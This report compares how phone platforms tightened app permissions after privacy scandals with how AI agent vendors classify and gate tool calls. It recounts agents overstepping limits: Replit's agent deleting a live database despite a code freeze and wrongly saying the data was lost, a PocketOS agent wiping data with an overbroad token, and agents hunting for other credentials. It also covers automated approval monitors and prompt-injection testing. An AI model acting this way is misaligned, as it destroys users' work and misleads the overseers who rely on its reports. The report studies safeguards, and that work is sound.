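Google responded that app makers were responsible for how they handled data, Android Central reported. Apple had tried to stop apps from sending data without permission earlier that year, after a dispute with the analytics company Flurry. PocketGamer.biz's *Android and iOS apps are transmitting user data to thirdparties* noted that the newspaper's results cast doubt on whether this had worked. In August 2011 Apple told developers that it would phase out the iPhone's permanent identifier, and from May 2013 it rejected apps that used it.

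Google moved more gradually. It introduced an advertising identifier that users could reset, and from August 2014 it required developers in its store to use that identifier for advertising. In 2015 it began requiring apps to get the user's permission to read the IMEI, through the same prompt that covered phone calls.

Many developers kept collecting the IMEI. AppCensus, a company that tests apps for privacy, reported in *Why do you even need the IMEI?* that 5,306 of the 92,326 apps it had examined (5.7%) were sending out the IMEI. Because these included popular apps, someone choosing an app had about a one in six chance of picking one that did this. Two of the three most common recipients were advertising companies, which AppCensus found hard to reconcile with Google's policies.

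In September 2019, Android 10 stopped ordinary apps from reading the IMEI and similar device identifiers. According to Google's *Device identifiers*, apps had previously needed only a runtime permission to read them, but now needed a permission reserved for system software. Google's *Immutable device IDs* says the restriction also covers apps built for Android 9 or earlier, although the user's default messaging app can still read the identifiers.

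Incidents cannot explain this delay, because the same newspaper story exposed both platforms and Apple began to act within eight months. Planning explains some of it, since advertisers needed a substitute before Google could take the old identifiers away. But the substitute was available by 2014, which leaves five years unexplained. Google's advertising income is a plausible reason for the remaining delay, though no document shows this.

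### Clipboard reading: a quick notice and a slow prompt

The clipboard holds whatever the user last copied, which may be a password or a home address. At the start of 2020, any open iPhone app could read it without notifying the user. The developers Talal Haj Bakry and Tommy Mysk reported this to Apple in January and, by their account, Apple replied that it saw no problem. On 24 February they published a demonstration of an app that used a copied photo to determine the user's location. On 10 March they named dozens of popular apps, including TikTok, that read the clipboard when the user opened them.

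On 22 June, Apple announced iOS 14, which displayed a notice when an app read something the user had copied elsewhere. Apple's reply in January suggests it had no such plan then, although the people who answer security reports may not know what the designers are working on. Three months is long enough to add a small banner. Apple also had an example to follow in Android 10, which had stopped most apps from reading the clipboard in the background the year before.

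The notice did not move the clipboard to a stricter tier, although the clipboard looks like the best case for the incident explanation after Path. Apps still got access automatically, but users were now told about it. The permission prompt came with iOS 16 in September 2022, two and a half years after the report about popular apps.

The notice also caused a scandal, so in this case the change to the operating system came before the publicity. Within days of Apple's announcement, people testing iOS 14 saw that TikTok was reading the clipboard every few keystrokes as they typed. TikTok said this was an anti-spam measure and removed it.

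### Meta, Yandex and connections inside the phone

Programs on the same device can connect to one another through localhost (the loopback address) without sending anything over the network. Web developers use it to test their sites, and some apps use it to sign people in. In *Bridges to Self*, Vlummens, Girish and colleagues discovered that Meta and the Russian internet company Yandex had used it on Android to link people's web browsing to their apps.

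Meta's method relied on the Meta Pixel, an advertising script on millions of websites. When someone switched from Facebook or Instagram to another app, the Meta app began listening on localhost in the background. If the person then opened a website with the Pixel, the script sent the app a cookie that identified the browser. The app forwarded the cookie to Meta, which could link it to the person's account. The Pixel separately sent Meta the same cookie and the address of the page, so Meta could identify who was visiting it. Clearing cookies or using private browsing did not prevent this.

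Yandex sent data in the other direction. Its apps gave the phone's advertising identifier to a script on the web page, which forwarded it to Yandex. The apps waited about three days before listening, so an hour-long test would have missed this.

Vlummens and colleagues visited the 100,000 most popular websites with a browser that imitated an Android phone. When browsing from the United States, they found 17,368 sites making local connections by WebRTC, a technology designed for video calls, and Meta was responsible for 99% of them. On 78% of the sites where Meta made local connections, it did so before the visitor had consented to tracking. Old web records showed that Yandex had started making such connections in February 2017 and Meta in September 2024. Some web developers noticed Meta's connections that September and asked about them on Meta's forum, but nobody answered.

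The researchers warned Google privately in March 2025 and went public on 3 June. Both companies stopped that day.

Six days later, Google (2025) announced that Chrome would ask users before a website could connect to their local network or to software on their own device. Google's stated aims were to prevent attacks on home routers and to stop sites from identifying people by the devices on their network, although the timing suggests a response to the scandal. Chrome had already been working on the problem for some time. Luo's *The Private Network Access (PNA) for non-secure contexts deprecation trial is ending* describes a related prompt in Chrome 124, with a trial due to end in February 2025, before the researchers contacted Google. According to Chromium, the project that develops Chrome's code, the new prompt replaced that earlier effort.

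Chrome released the prompt on 28 October 2025. It did not yet cover WebRTC, which Meta had been using when it stopped. Chrome had tried blocking particular WebRTC techniques, but this had not worked well. After its engineers said in May that they would disable one, Meta switched to another within weeks. In January 2026, *Intent to Ship* (Chao, 2026) announced that Chrome would split its permission in two, one for the local network and one for software on the same device. The scandal is more likely to have influenced this change, because the researchers had argued that the two needed separate treatment.

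Android's response is harder to interpret. Android 17, released in June 2026, has a new permission for reaching other devices on the local network, such as televisions and printers. Google's *Behavior changes* justifies it as protection against "covert user tracking and fingerprinting", which could describe what Meta did. However, the permission does not cover localhost, so it would not have stopped Meta. The scandal did not prompt it either, since Google had already put an optional version in test releases of Android 16 in early 2025. Apple had required the same permission on iPhones since iOS 14. As with many earlier Android changes, apps built for older versions are exempt, according to Google's *Local network permission*.

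Google did consider a rule for localhost, and included a separate permission for it in the first test version of Android 17 in February 2026. CommonsWare's *Random Musings on the Android 17 Beta 1* (2026) guessed that Google wanted to stop advertising code from contacting other apps without users' knowledge. According to Google's draft developer guide, two apps could connect only if both had declared the permission. Users would not have seen a prompt, so Meta could have declared it without anyone noticing, but the tracking would still have failed in any browser whose maker had not declared it too.

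That permission was gone by the time Google published its list of changes for the finished version. Android Developers mentions only a block on localhost traffic between the work and personal profiles that some employers set up on a phone. Google's *What's new for enterprise in Android 17* says the block is meant to protect corporate data. The researchers had also reported that leak in June 2025, so Google may have been acting on their work. But Bayton's *Android 17 enterprise features* (2026) confirms that apps in the same profile can still connect, and most people have only one profile.

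The block disrupted at least one small developer's app. Ventral Digital's *Inter Profile Sharing* gives instructions for restoring the file-sharing app, which had depended on localhost to move data between profiles.

Android's permissions therefore have not changed for the tracking that made the news. According to IMDEA Networks, Narseo Vallina-Rodríguez, who led the research, saw the lack of control over localhost as the fundamental problem. On Android 17, protection against a repeat depends mostly on the browser.

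### Notifications and Bluetooth: changes without a scandal

In August 2022, Android 13 began asking users whether an app could send them notifications. Until then, every Android app could send them by default, and users had to turn them off in the settings. Google said the change would help people focus on the notifications that mattered to them. Many people found notifications irritating, but no case of misuse comparable to Path's preceded the change.

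Google was also unusually strict about older apps. Any app newly installed on Android 13 triggered the prompt, even if it was built for an earlier version. The only difference for older apps was that their developers couldn't choose when the prompt appeared.

The iPhone had asked about notifications for more than ten years by then. If competition explains Android's prompt, it worked very slowly.

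Android 12 had changed the rules for Bluetooth the year before. A phone that scans for Bluetooth devices can give away its position, because some shops and museums have transmitters at known spots. Google had therefore required apps to get location permission before scanning, and its *Privacy in Android 10* specifies that the permission had to be for precise location. This protected people from secret tracking, but it also made a headphone app ask for the user's location. Many users would have agreed, and the app could then have collected their location for any purpose.

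Android 12 gave Bluetooth its own permission, in a group called "nearby devices". Developers who declared that their app did not use Bluetooth scans to work out location no longer had to request location permission. The closest thing to an incident came in 2020, when some European governments objected to Google's rule that Android users had to switch on location for contact-tracing apps that used only Bluetooth. Apple had also introduced a Bluetooth prompt in 2019.

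Google has since weakened another protection by putting Android 17's local-network permission in the new group. Someone who has let a fitness app connect to a watch by Bluetooth will not see a second prompt if the app later asks to reach other devices on their home network.

### How long the changes took

The table gives the time from each scandal until the change was announced or publicly previewed, and until it was released or enforced. The last column counts from an earlier warning or incident. The count for Path starts on 7 February because that was the date in the United States when Thampi posted from Singapore.

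| Change | Scandal | Days to announcement or preview | Days to release or enforcement | Time to release from an earlier warning or incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts prompt, iPhone | Path, 7 February 2012 | 8 | 225 | About 4 years (Aurora Feint, 2008) |
| Location prompt, Android | Flashlight app, 5 December 2013 | 539 | 669 | About 5 years (TaintDroid, 2010) |
| Store rule for call logs, Android | Facebook, 21 March 2018 | 201 | About 290 | 2 to 3 years (criticism of Facebook, 2016) |
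| Device identifiers closed, Android | *Wall Street Journal*, 18 December 2010 | 3,007 | 3,181 | About 9 years (TaintDroid, 2010) |
| Clipboard notice, iPhone | Popular apps named, 10 March 2020 | 104 | 190 | About 7 months (demonstration, 2020) |
| Local-connection prompt, Chrome | Meta and Yandex, 3 June 2025 | 6 | 147 | About 5 years (eBay, 2020) |
| Localhost block between profiles, Android | Meta and Yandex, 3 June 2025 | About 255 | About a year | About 6 years (eBay, 2020) |

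The eBay entries refer to the discovery that eBay's website checked which local connections were open on visitors' computers. This was an early sign that websites could misuse localhost, but it was a weaker warning than the others because Vlummens and colleagues classify such checks as a common way to detect fraud.

Platforms look much slower when the delay is measured from the earlier date. Only the clipboard notice, the mildest of the measures, came within a year of the first warning listed.

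A short delay is also poor evidence that a scandal caused a change. Chrome's delay of six days is the shortest in the table, but Chrome also has the clearest record of work that began before the scandal. Path's eight-day delay is stronger evidence, because there is no sign that Apple was already building a contacts prompt.

The table has no row for localhost connections within a profile on Android, because that delay has not ended.

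### The four questions across all the cases

There is good evidence that work began after the scandal only for the contacts prompt, and fairly good evidence for the clipboard notice. Chrome's later split and Android's abandoned localhost permission also came after the Meta and Yandex disclosure, and may have resulted from it. Work on Android's location prompts and on the local-network prompts in Chrome and Android began before the scandals. For call logs, the dates are consistent with work starting either before or after the scandal. Google closed off access to device identifiers so long after the scandal that the order is only weak evidence of a connection.

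Earlier misuse is evidence against the incident explanation in most of these cases. Apps had taken contacts, locations and device identifiers for years, and the practice had been publicly reported, before the platforms tightened the relevant permissions. The pressure explanation fits contacts and call logs better, because Congress was paying attention by the time the platform acted. It fits device identifiers poorly, because a national newspaper reported on them in 2010 and US senators questioned Apple and Google about mobile privacy in 2011, yet Google didn't tighten access to them until 2019.

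The scope of the changes does not support one explanation over the others. The contacts and location changes extended to other kinds of data, and the identifier rule also covered SIM card serial numbers. The clipboard notice and the call-log rule covered little beyond what had caused the complaints. Chrome's prompt protected routers, which had nothing to do with Meta, but at first left out the connections Meta had used.

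Platforms made comparable changes to notifications, Bluetooth and approximate location without an incident. These cases are strong evidence against the idea that platforms act only after scandals. They are weaker evidence that platforms planned the changes, because Apple had introduced a related control before Google in all three. The cases are also few and were not chosen at random, so they can show that a pattern has exceptions but not how often it holds.

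### Could platforms have ranked the risks beforehand?

If a platform knew in advance which permissions people most wanted to control, it would not need to wait for a scandal. *I've Got 99 Problems, But Vibration Ain't One* (Felt, Egelman and Wagner, 2012) surveyed 3,115 smartphone users about how upset they would be by 99 things an app might do with 54 powers, and ranked the risks by their answers. Forty-one people also discussed the risks in their own words. They found the lowest-ranked risks merely annoying, but said they might seek legal or financial redress for the highest-ranked.

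The highest-ranked risks included losing money and data, for example through premium-rate text messages or the deletion of all the user's contacts. Vibrating the phone without permission ranked near the bottom.

| Risk | Level of concern | Android, early 2012 | Android, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending premium-rate texts | Very high | Granted at install | Granted by a prompt, to approved apps only |
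| Deleting contacts | Very high | Granted at install | Granted by a prompt |
| Vibrating the phone | Very low | Automatic | Automatic |

Android's permission tiers in 2012 reflected these risks, but crudely. The list shown at install presented sending texts much like dozens of less risky permissions. The iPhone handled texts better, since the user had to press "send" on each one, but it handled contacts much worse, since any app could delete them. Both systems have since moved closer to the ranking.

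In *How to Ask For Permission*, Felt, Egelman and colleagues (2012) turned the survey into a procedure for choosing a permission's tier. Under this procedure, a platform grants a permission automatically if the user can easily undo the result or if misuse would only be annoying. Otherwise, it builds consent into the task itself where possible, for example by letting the user pick which photos to share. It uses a prompt only where that is impossible, and an install-time warning only for something that has to work later without the user present, such as wiping a stolen phone.

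They applied this to 83 permissions and would have granted 55% automatically, built 23% into the task, used prompts for 16% and left 6% for installation. They also checked 20 popular free iPhone apps against the scheme and found that users would have seen an average of one prompt for every four apps.

At least for contacts, the platforms had a workable design long before they used it. Felt and colleagues proposed a contacts picker in August 2012, but Apple did not introduce a way to share selected contacts until 2024, and Google did not until 2026. Felt and colleagues also warned that developers who could choose between a picker and full access would often choose full access. Google's new store rule for contacts addresses that problem.

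The procedure would have automatically let apps send notifications, as Android did at the time, because an unwanted notification is only a nuisance. Android 13 later required apps to ask the user first. Felt and colleagues had allowed for such exceptions, noting that automatic access may be unsuitable where many developers have a motive to abuse it. Almost every app maker benefits from getting users' attention, so a minor annoyance can become a constant one, which a ranking based on the harm from a single act would not account for.

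Surveys probably also understate risks that are hard to picture. Most people can imagine losing their contacts, but the harm from sharing an IMEI builds up as companies combine records that the phone's owner never sees.

Several browser engineers told Vlummens and colleagues that they had not considered that a website and an app could work together to track users through localhost. Users could not have ranked a risk that even these engineers had not thought of.

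## How AI agents' tools are classed, and what changed after agent incidents

An AI agent acts by making tool calls, each a single request to a tool, such as reading a file, sending an email or deleting a database. The companies that build agents sort these calls into tool classes and apply one approval rule to each class. An agent may make some calls freely, must ask a person before making others, and may never make the rest. Two important sets of classes date from early 2025, months before a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a user's live database and made the risk widely known.

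### OpenAI's rules for a browsing agent

In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used websites much as a person does, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. According to the *Operator System Card* (2025), OpenAI sorted tasks and actions into several classes, not just allowed and forbidden, based on how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse them.

| Rule | Example |
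|---|---|
| Operator acts freely | Searching for a pair of shoes |
| Operator asks first | Buying the shoes, sending an email, deleting a calendar event |
| The user has to keep watching | Working in the user's email account |
| The user takes over | Typing a password or card number |
| Operator refuses | Making a bank transfer, trading stocks |

Before release, OpenAI ran the agent without safeguards on 100 tasks like those it expected people to request. The agent made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to reverse within minutes, but the other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90%.

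Operator's confirmations were weaker than a phone's permission prompts in one respect. A phone's operating system enforces its prompts, but OpenAI trained Operator's model to request confirmation, so the user saw a request only if the model identified the action as needing one. In a test of 607 tasks, it requested confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. The rule that the user had to watch was firmer, because Operator paused automatically when the user left the page.

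OpenAI kept the confirmation rule when it later moved Operator to a newer model. These classes came from OpenAI's own testing and from outside testers it had hired to look for weaknesses. No public scandal prompted them, which is what the planning explanation would predict.

### Hints that describe each tool

OpenAI could write detailed rules for Operator because it controlled the whole product, but many agents use tools made by others. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to such tools. A program called a server offers the tools, and the application that runs the agent, called the client, controls when they are used. Since March 2025, the standard has let a server attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

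| Hint | What it indicates | Assumed if the server omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | No |
| Destructive | The tool can delete or overwrite things as well as add them | Yes |
| Idempotent | Repeating the same call has no further effect | No |
| Open-world | The tool deals with outside systems, such as websites | Yes |

The defaults are cautious, so a client that follows them treats an unlabelled tool as one that might destroy data. A client might let the agent use a read-only tool freely but ask the user to confirm before it uses a destructive one. The open-world hint also matters after the call, because anything a tool retrieves from outside could contain instructions planted by an attacker.

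However, each server writes its own hints, and a dishonest server can label a tool read-only when it deletes files. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the design how a client could use information it could not trust. Another contributor, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore all hints from untrusted servers. Under the final standard, clients are to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and each client decides how much weight to give them.

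Developers also write an Android app's manifest, but Android enforces it, so an app that doesn't declare the contacts permission cannot read contacts. Nothing in MCP stops a tool with a read-only label from deleting something. The protocol's maintainers recommend sandboxes or network controls for anyone who needs a guarantee.

The hints also had less influence in practice than the standard allows. According to the March 2026 Model Context Protocol post, many servers omitted them, and some clients applied the defaults more strictly than others. Most clients trusted any server the user had chosen to install, much as Android once treated installing an app as consent to every permission it listed. No client showed the hints in its approval prompts.

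### Four calls to a database

Suppose a company gives an agent four tools for its customer database: one reads a table, one adds a row, one deletes a table, and one changes the password that other programs use to connect. The database is inside the company's network, so the developer sets the open-world hint to "no" for all four tools.

| Call | Read-only | Destructive | Idempotent | Likely class |
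|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a table | Yes | No | Yes | Run freely |
| Add a row | No | No | No | Depends on the client |
| Delete a table | No | Yes | Yes | Ask first |
| Change a credential | No | Depends on the author | Yes | Depends on the author and the client |

Adding a row changes the database but destroys nothing, so a cautious client would ask for approval and a permissive one would not. Changing the password is harder to class. It overwrites the old password, so it is destructive if that word covers any change other than a pure addition. But the documentation for Nuxt, a framework for building websites, marks its example update tool as non-destructive, and StackOne, which sells ready-made connections between agents and business software, marks a tool as destructive only if it deletes something. Under Nuxt's or StackOne's labeling, a client could let the agent change the password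 without asking, and every program that relied on the old one would lose its connection.

If the author left out the hints, a strict client would ask about all four calls, including the harmless one. Some toolkits avoid this by reversing the defaults. Zitnik Lab's *Source code for tooluniverse.tool_defaults* treats a tool as read-only and non-destructive unless its author specifies otherwise. That is reasonable for the database lookups the setting was written for, but if an author forgot to label a tool that deletes tables, it would fall into the loosest class.

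Before approving the deletion, a person would most want to know whether the table contains made-up test records or the company's only copy of its orders, whether a backup exists, and how long the company has to undo a mistake. Even accurate hints don't include this information. The idempotent hint can even sound reassuring, though it means only that deleting the table twice does no more harm than deleting it once.

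The hints for reading a table have a different gap, because a label on one tool cannot show the risk of combining it with others. Reading the table changes nothing, but the table may contain customers' addresses. If the same agent can also read messages from strangers and send messages out, an attacker could plant instructions that lead it to send those addresses away. By March 2026 the Model Context Protocol project had five open proposals for additional labels or related features. One, on how sensitive data is and how far to trust it, came from GitHub and OpenAI, which had both run into the gap in their own products.

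### Approval modes in a coding agent

Coding agents need a different arrangement, because they mostly work by running commands, and one command can do almost anything. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two layers of control in Codex, its coding agent. A sandbox limits what the commands Codex runs can technically do, and an approval policy determines when Codex has to ask for permission to exceed those limits.

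By default, Codex on a user's computer can read files, and it can edit files and run commands within the project folder. It needs approval to change files elsewhere or use the network. The operating system enforces these limits, so they do not depend on the model detecting a risky command. Users can choose a stricter, read-only mode. They can also remove the sandbox and the approvals completely, but OpenAI advises against this.

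Codex also partly accounts for whether a mistake could be undone. It recommends the default mode for folders under version control (a system that records earlier versions of files) and read-only mode for other folders. It also stops the agent's commands from changing the folder that stores the version history.

For outside tools, Codex uses the MCP hints. It always requires approval for a call to a tool marked as destructive, even if the tool is also marked as read-only. In the database example, Codex would therefore require approval before deleting the table. It might not require approval before changing the password if the tool's author had followed Nuxt's example.

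### Replit deletes a live database

Replit lets people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was testing it when the agent deleted his live database. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

Lemkin had declared a "code freeze", meaning the agent was to change nothing without his approval. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze was only an instruction, and Replit's software did not enforce it. The software also did not separate Lemkin's experiments from his live data. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that, at the time, Replit used one database for previewing, testing and running an app.

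The lasting damage was smaller than the headlines suggested. The agent's replies wrongly stated that Lemkin could not recover the data, but he restored it with Replit's rollback feature. According to heise online, the app was only a demonstration, though he lost about 100 hours of work.

Lemkin posted about the deletion on 18 July, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on 20 July, according to LatestLY. Masad called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit had begun giving apps separate databases for development and live use. By 24 July the separation was standard for new apps, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. Plushcap's *Introducing a safer way to Vibe Code with Replit Databases* describes the separation as a test release that Replit planned to extend to all users. On 1 August, Replit (2025) announced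 a new database screen that made the development and live databases easier to tell apart.

A weekend is very little time to build a second database for every new app, so Replit may have had the work under way already. Even so, the incident probably affected the timing, since Masad presented the release as a response to Lemkin's post.

Replit now states that its agent cannot modify an app's production database, which holds the live data. For most apps, the agent can view that data through a read-only copy. The agent's changes to the structure of the development database still reach the production database when the user publishes the app, but Replit flags any that could remove data and waits for the user's approval. Replit makes this promise about the databases it supplies, but some apps store their data with another company.

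### PocketOS loses its database and backups

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's production database and the backups stored with it. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the founder, Crane, identified the agent as Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

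The agent had been doing routine work in a test environment. NeuralTrust, a security company, notes that PocketOS had given the agent project rules and that Cursor advertised protection against destructive actions, but neither prevented the deletion.

The database was on Railway, a cloud hosting service. Abdelwahab explains in Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the agent used an access token, a kind of password for programs, stored on the user's computer. The token gave access to everything in the Railway account. Railway also offered tokens limited to one project, but Abdelwahab concedes that the company had not made the choice clear. Crane adds that PocketOS had created the token for a different purpose.

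Railway carried out the deletion immediately, as it did for any program with a valid token. A person who deleted the same database on Railway's website would have had 48 hours to change their mind. Abdelwahab had described that delay earlier in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*. The website also required the user to be an administrator and to pass a second login check if they had set one up. Railway had therefore recognized the danger of a hasty deletion, but had not extended the delay to requests from programs.

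Railway first indicated that it could not recover the data, and Crane said his newest usable backup was three months old. But Railway also kept disaster backups at another site and had restored the database by 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

Within days of the deletion, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs and also delayed the deletion of backups. It promised to make clearer what each token allows. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident.

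The MCP hints would not have helped PocketOS, because the agent sent its request directly to Railway's API and no client had a labelled tool to check. Railway also offers an MCP server with a fixed set of tools, where users choose which projects an agent can reach, but an agent can easily bypass those limits by using a separate route with fewer checks.

### More losses in 2026

Deletions continued after Railway's change. In July, an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*. Backups restored only part of the data, a worse outcome than at Replit or PocketOS. Antipov presents the case as a lesson in the consequences of giving an agent unlimited rights.

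*'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At that speed, a person watching the screen would have had little chance to save most of them. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to junctions, which are links that make a folder stored in one place appear in another. Because of these links, a deletion that seems to stay within one folder can reach files elsewhere.

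In October, an AI agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a whole season of a Swedish reality show (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). The agent had access to the production server, and months of work were lost, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that the professor lost a year of lecture notes as well as the syllabus.

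None of these losses is as clearly linked to a vendor's change as the ones at Replit and PocketOS. These are only the cases that reached the news. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. Cyera sells data-security products, so it has an interest in a high number. The count also doesn't measure how often agents cause damage relative to how much people use them.

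### Incidents inside Anthropic

Anthropic also learned from cases that caused no public scandal. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an internal log of occasions when agents went further than employees had intended. One agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. Others uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and tried to alter a production database.

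Anthropic used such cases in designing an automated check for Claude Code, introduced in March 2026. The check has more than 20 rules about what to block, such as destroying or leaking data, disabling security logs, or skipping the review of changes to shared systems. In one example adapted from the log, an agent ran into a login error and searched for other tokens it could use. The check would block this because those tokens might be meant for a different task.

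Something very similar happened at PocketOS a month later. Anthropic, which made the model PocketOS was using, had already written a rule against this kind of behaviour, but the rule was part of Claude Code and PocketOS was running the model in Cursor. On a phone, one company sets the permissions for every app, whereas an agent's tool classes can change with the product even when the model stays the same.

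### How the changes compare with those on phones

The changes to agents only partly fit the five ways in which phone platforms tightened access.

| Change | Closest equivalent on phones | Time from the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Replit separates development data from live data | Splitting a permission | 2 days from Lemkin's post to the announcement |
| Replit bars its agent from modifying live data | Removing access, with a read-only substitute | In place by late 2026 |
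| Railway delays deletions by 48 hours | None | A few days |
| Anthropic's check blocks listed kinds of action | A store rule, but applied to every call | Not published |

Railway's change left access as easy to get as before. An agent with the same token can still ask Railway to delete a database, but the owner now has two days to notice. A delay would have done little for the people in the phone cases, because it cannot retrieve an address book that a company has already copied. For the same reason, it would not help if an agent leaked a customer database instead of deleting it.

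Anthropic's rules resemble a store rule because the company decides what is acceptable, but its check evaluates each call in light of the user's request. The check can therefore allow an agent to delete one file and block it from deleting another.

### Automated checks replace prompts

Neither Replit nor Railway responded to its incident mainly by adding a permission prompt, the most visible remedy on phones. By then, the makers of coding agents were trying to show fewer prompts because users approved nearly all of them. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of prompts. In August, its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the rate at 97%.

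Many users had already found ways to see fewer prompts. By June, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

On 14 August, Anthropic made the automated check, which it calls auto mode, the default for new sessions on several paid plans. Users who had set a different default kept it. Claude Code previously asked by default before running commands or modifying files. In auto mode, it reads files and edits those in the project without asking, and a separate AI model reviews most other actions. That model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might make a dangerous action sound reasonable. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to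 asking.

Anthropic justified the change with a study of 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts. This supports the warning in Android's old documentation that repeated dialogs train people to press "OK".

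The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had less to lose than someone working on a real project. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But an AI model graded the harm. Users had also chosen their own modes, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap.

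Anthropic had been more cautious in March, when the check missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, about nine in all. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic wrote that the check was a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all prompts, but arguably worse for anyone who carefully reviewed every action. In August, Anthropic still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

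Auto mode therefore loosened the rules for some users and tightened them for others. It moved many calls out of the class that needs a person's approval, the opposite of what Apple did with contacts. But it was stricter for users who had turned off all checks. It also set aside users' broadest rules for skipping approval, and it never approves sending secrets outside. A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

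OpenAI made a similar but optional change to Codex in the spring of 2026. Its Auto-review feature sends approval requests to a second AI agent instead of the user. Vaughan (2026) stresses in *Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals* that this changes who reviews a request but not what the sandbox allows. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists the main things the feature should block, including leaking private data, searching for credentials and causing irreversible damage.

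OpenAI reported that sessions with Auto-review stopped for a person's approval about 200 times less often. On the company's own traffic, the reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests it received. OpenAI also reported that 99.93% of all actions went ahead, including those that stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. These figures imply that about 8% of actions reached the reviewer.

The automated reviewer, which is designed to catch dangerous actions, approves 99% of requests, so Anthropic's 97% approval rate does not by itself show that people approve carelessly. Most requests may be harmless. The two rates are not directly comparable because the products send different actions for review. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands is much better evidence of inattention than its approval rate is.

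Anthropic also paid a testing company, Trajectory Labs, to see whether instructions hidden in outside content could lead agents to do harm. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's three newest models in auto mode. Even with permission checks turned off, an average of only 0.09% succeeded against its latest models, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. The same attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against an OpenAI model using Auto-review, though OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

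On 22 October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. That will bring automated approval to many people who do not write software and may not have version control to undo a mistake. Anthropic said it had used its tests to improve auto mode across all its products, but the results it published in August cover only Claude Code.

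## Will agent tool classes be set only after harm? The arguments on each side

OpenAI sorted Operator's actions into classes before releasing it, while Replit and Railway added protections within days of an agent deleting a customer's database. It is unclear which pattern will become normal. One view is that vendors will restrict a kind of tool call only after it has done damage. A more hopeful view is that the dangerous kinds are obvious enough to classify in advance. Several security researchers think fixed classes are a mistake either way, because the same call can be harmless in one task and disastrous in another.

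### The case that vendors will wait for harm

Competition gives vendors a reason to wait. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, argues that AI companies have clear financial incentives to offer the best model on the market, and that holding back gives rivals an opening. When OpenAI cancelled a release in September 2026, some users promised to switch to Anthropic. OpenAI wrote in a post on its Preparedness Framework, its policy on the most serious risks, that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment.

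Jackson and OpenAI were discussing whole models, so applying their point to tool classes is an inference, though it seems a reasonable one. A strict class interrupts every user, but the harm it prevents would have reached only a few. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a similar tension in how models behave, saying developers had to find "the right line between staying within scope, but also avoiding laziness" (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*). An agent that keeps stopping to check can look lazy to the person waiting for it.

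Restrictions also break things that already work. On phones, Google exempted older apps from its 2012 call-log rule to keep them running. If a company's agent deleted old records every night and the vendor moved deletion into the "ask first" class, the job would be waiting for approval each morning. The longer a tool call runs without approval, the more routines come to depend on it, so a vendor that delays a restriction will disrupt more of them.

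The last argument is that nobody can foresee rare harms. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that the relevant contexts and norms may be hard to identify in advance, since an agent can work in many settings at once and turn one instruction into actions across several services. On phones, tracking through localhost surprised even some browser engineers. But this argument does not fit the PocketOS deletion, because Railway already delayed deletions made through its own website.

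### The case for setting classes in advance

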